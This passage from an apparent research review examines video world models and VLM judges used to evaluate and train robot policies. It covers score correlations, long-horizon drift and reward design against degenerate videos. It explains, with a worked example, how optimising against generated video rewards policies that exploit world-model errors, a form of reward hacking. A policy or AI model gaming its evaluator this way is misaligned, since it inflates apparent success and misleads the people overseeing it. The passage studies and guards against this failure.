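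The high correlations are partly built in, because the human score includes a point for a faithful video. A measure can therefore correlate with it by detecting good pictures, without predicting outcomes any better. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% has a similar problem, because it is a gain in the average of six automatic measures, and one of them, semantic alignment, barely correlated with the human scores.

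A video model's accuracy on short clips poorly predicts its accuracy over long episodes. Over the first eight seconds, the SVD model matched the real video slightly better than Cosmos 2.5 did, pixel for pixel (14.05 against 13.65 decibels, where higher is better). By the last eight seconds of a 40-second episode, SVD had dropped to 6.88, while Cosmos was still at 12.83. Each new segment starts from the previous one, so a small error in a cup's position can grow until it changes the outcome.

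How the actions enter the model also matters, because a world model that barely responds to them can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one, however realistic its video looks. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match with the real arm's path, a small video model scored 0.158 with no information about the actions. Supplying them through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets the video features draw on separate action data, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing them as maps lined up with the pixels raised it to 0.353.

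Paying three annotators per episode is expensive, so Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to give the same scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. Its weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.73, short of the near-perfect agreement they claim. The kappa and the size of the errors together imply that the scores varied little, with a standard deviation of roughly half a level, so coming within one level was easy, as in the PlaySuite test. The judge still seems good enough to compare whole world models, because errors on single videos average out.

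Several challenge entries overestimated success in closed-loop tests on four tasks, which were scored with the VLM's help. GigaWorld-1, which the team built using these findings, gave estimates closer to the real success rates. The researchers still list as a problem to solve that generated video can show success where contact would actually fail.

### Optimising against generated video

The high correlations were measured on policies that had not been trained inside the generated video. Training a policy there also favours behaviour that exploits errors in the world model and the judge.

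Tu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the world model itself. They wanted HF-WM to learn what failures look like without recordings of failures, so they altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper while it was carrying an object. HF-WM generated four videos for each altered sequence, and training favoured those with the highest reward. One part of the reward came from a learned scorer that compared the movement in the video with the actions. The other came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which answered eight yes-or-no questions about the physics, such as whether an object was floating without support.

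Using either the physics questions or the movement score alone led to bad videos. With only the physics questions, HF-WM tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, which broke no physical law, or plausible movements that contradicted the actions. With only the movement score, the arm moved as instructed, but objects behaved impossibly and the background degraded.

The researchers combined the two and added safeguards. Gemini writes its questions before it sees any of the four videos, so it can't fit them to what a video shows. Three of the eight questions cover severe faults, such as objects passing through each other. A video that fails any of these gets a capped physics reward and nothing for matching the actions, so accurate movement can't make up for an impossible event. After this training, a cup that had hung in the air when the gripper opened fell as it should.

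The measured gains were small. On failed runs, the error in the inferred actions fell from 0.376 to 0.336 with both rewards, but rose to 0.398 with the physics questions alone. Comparisons with real recordings also showed a modest improvement with both rewards, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the models that supplied the reward.

Choosing among a few candidate actions is a milder form of optimisation. In another test by Tu and colleagues, a policy proposed four short sequences of movement at each decision. HF-WM generated a video of each sequence's result, Robometer scored the videos, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. Success on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. Success was measured by running the chosen actions in the simulator, so a misleading video could not inflate this result.

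Chen and colleagues searched more widely. Their planner sampled many sequences of actions, kept those whose predicted final image looked most like a picture of the goal, and then sampled similar sequences. On a real robot it succeeded in 18 of 40 attempts, compared with 17 of 40 for an ordinary policy. The world model was therefore accurate enough for planning, but a difference of one attempt is too small to show that the planner was better than the policy.

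Training a policy on generated video would push it far more strongly toward the mistakes that the world model repairs. Suppose one policy really shelves the cup in 30% of attempts and otherwise closes its fingers 2 centimetres to the side, a mistake that the world model repairs 80% of the time. Its predicted success is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%. Another policy really shelves the cup in 60% of attempts and otherwise knocks it over, which the world model repairs only 10% of the time. Its predicted success is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64%. Training would therefore favour the first policy, which really succeeds half as often, even if the judge scored every generated video correctly.

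A warning when the video becomes unreliable would help, but only some errors produce visible signs. In one example from Li and colleagues, a faulty policy threw both arms straight up and the generated video collapsed into coloured blocks. They suggest using such collapses to detect dangerous behaviour, but a collapse is better evidence that the policy's internal code was unfamiliar to the world model. A dangerous movement with a familiar code could produce a clear video. The repaired grasp also produces no visible warning, because its video looks like an ordinary success.

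Real trials during training can catch failures that go unnoticed when agents are judged on generated video. *VLAW*, for example, adds labelled real episodes in every round, which would show if predicted success rose and real success didn't. People can then watch the generated videos of the failed attempts to find out whether the world model wrongly showed the task succeeding or the judge scored a visible failure as a success.
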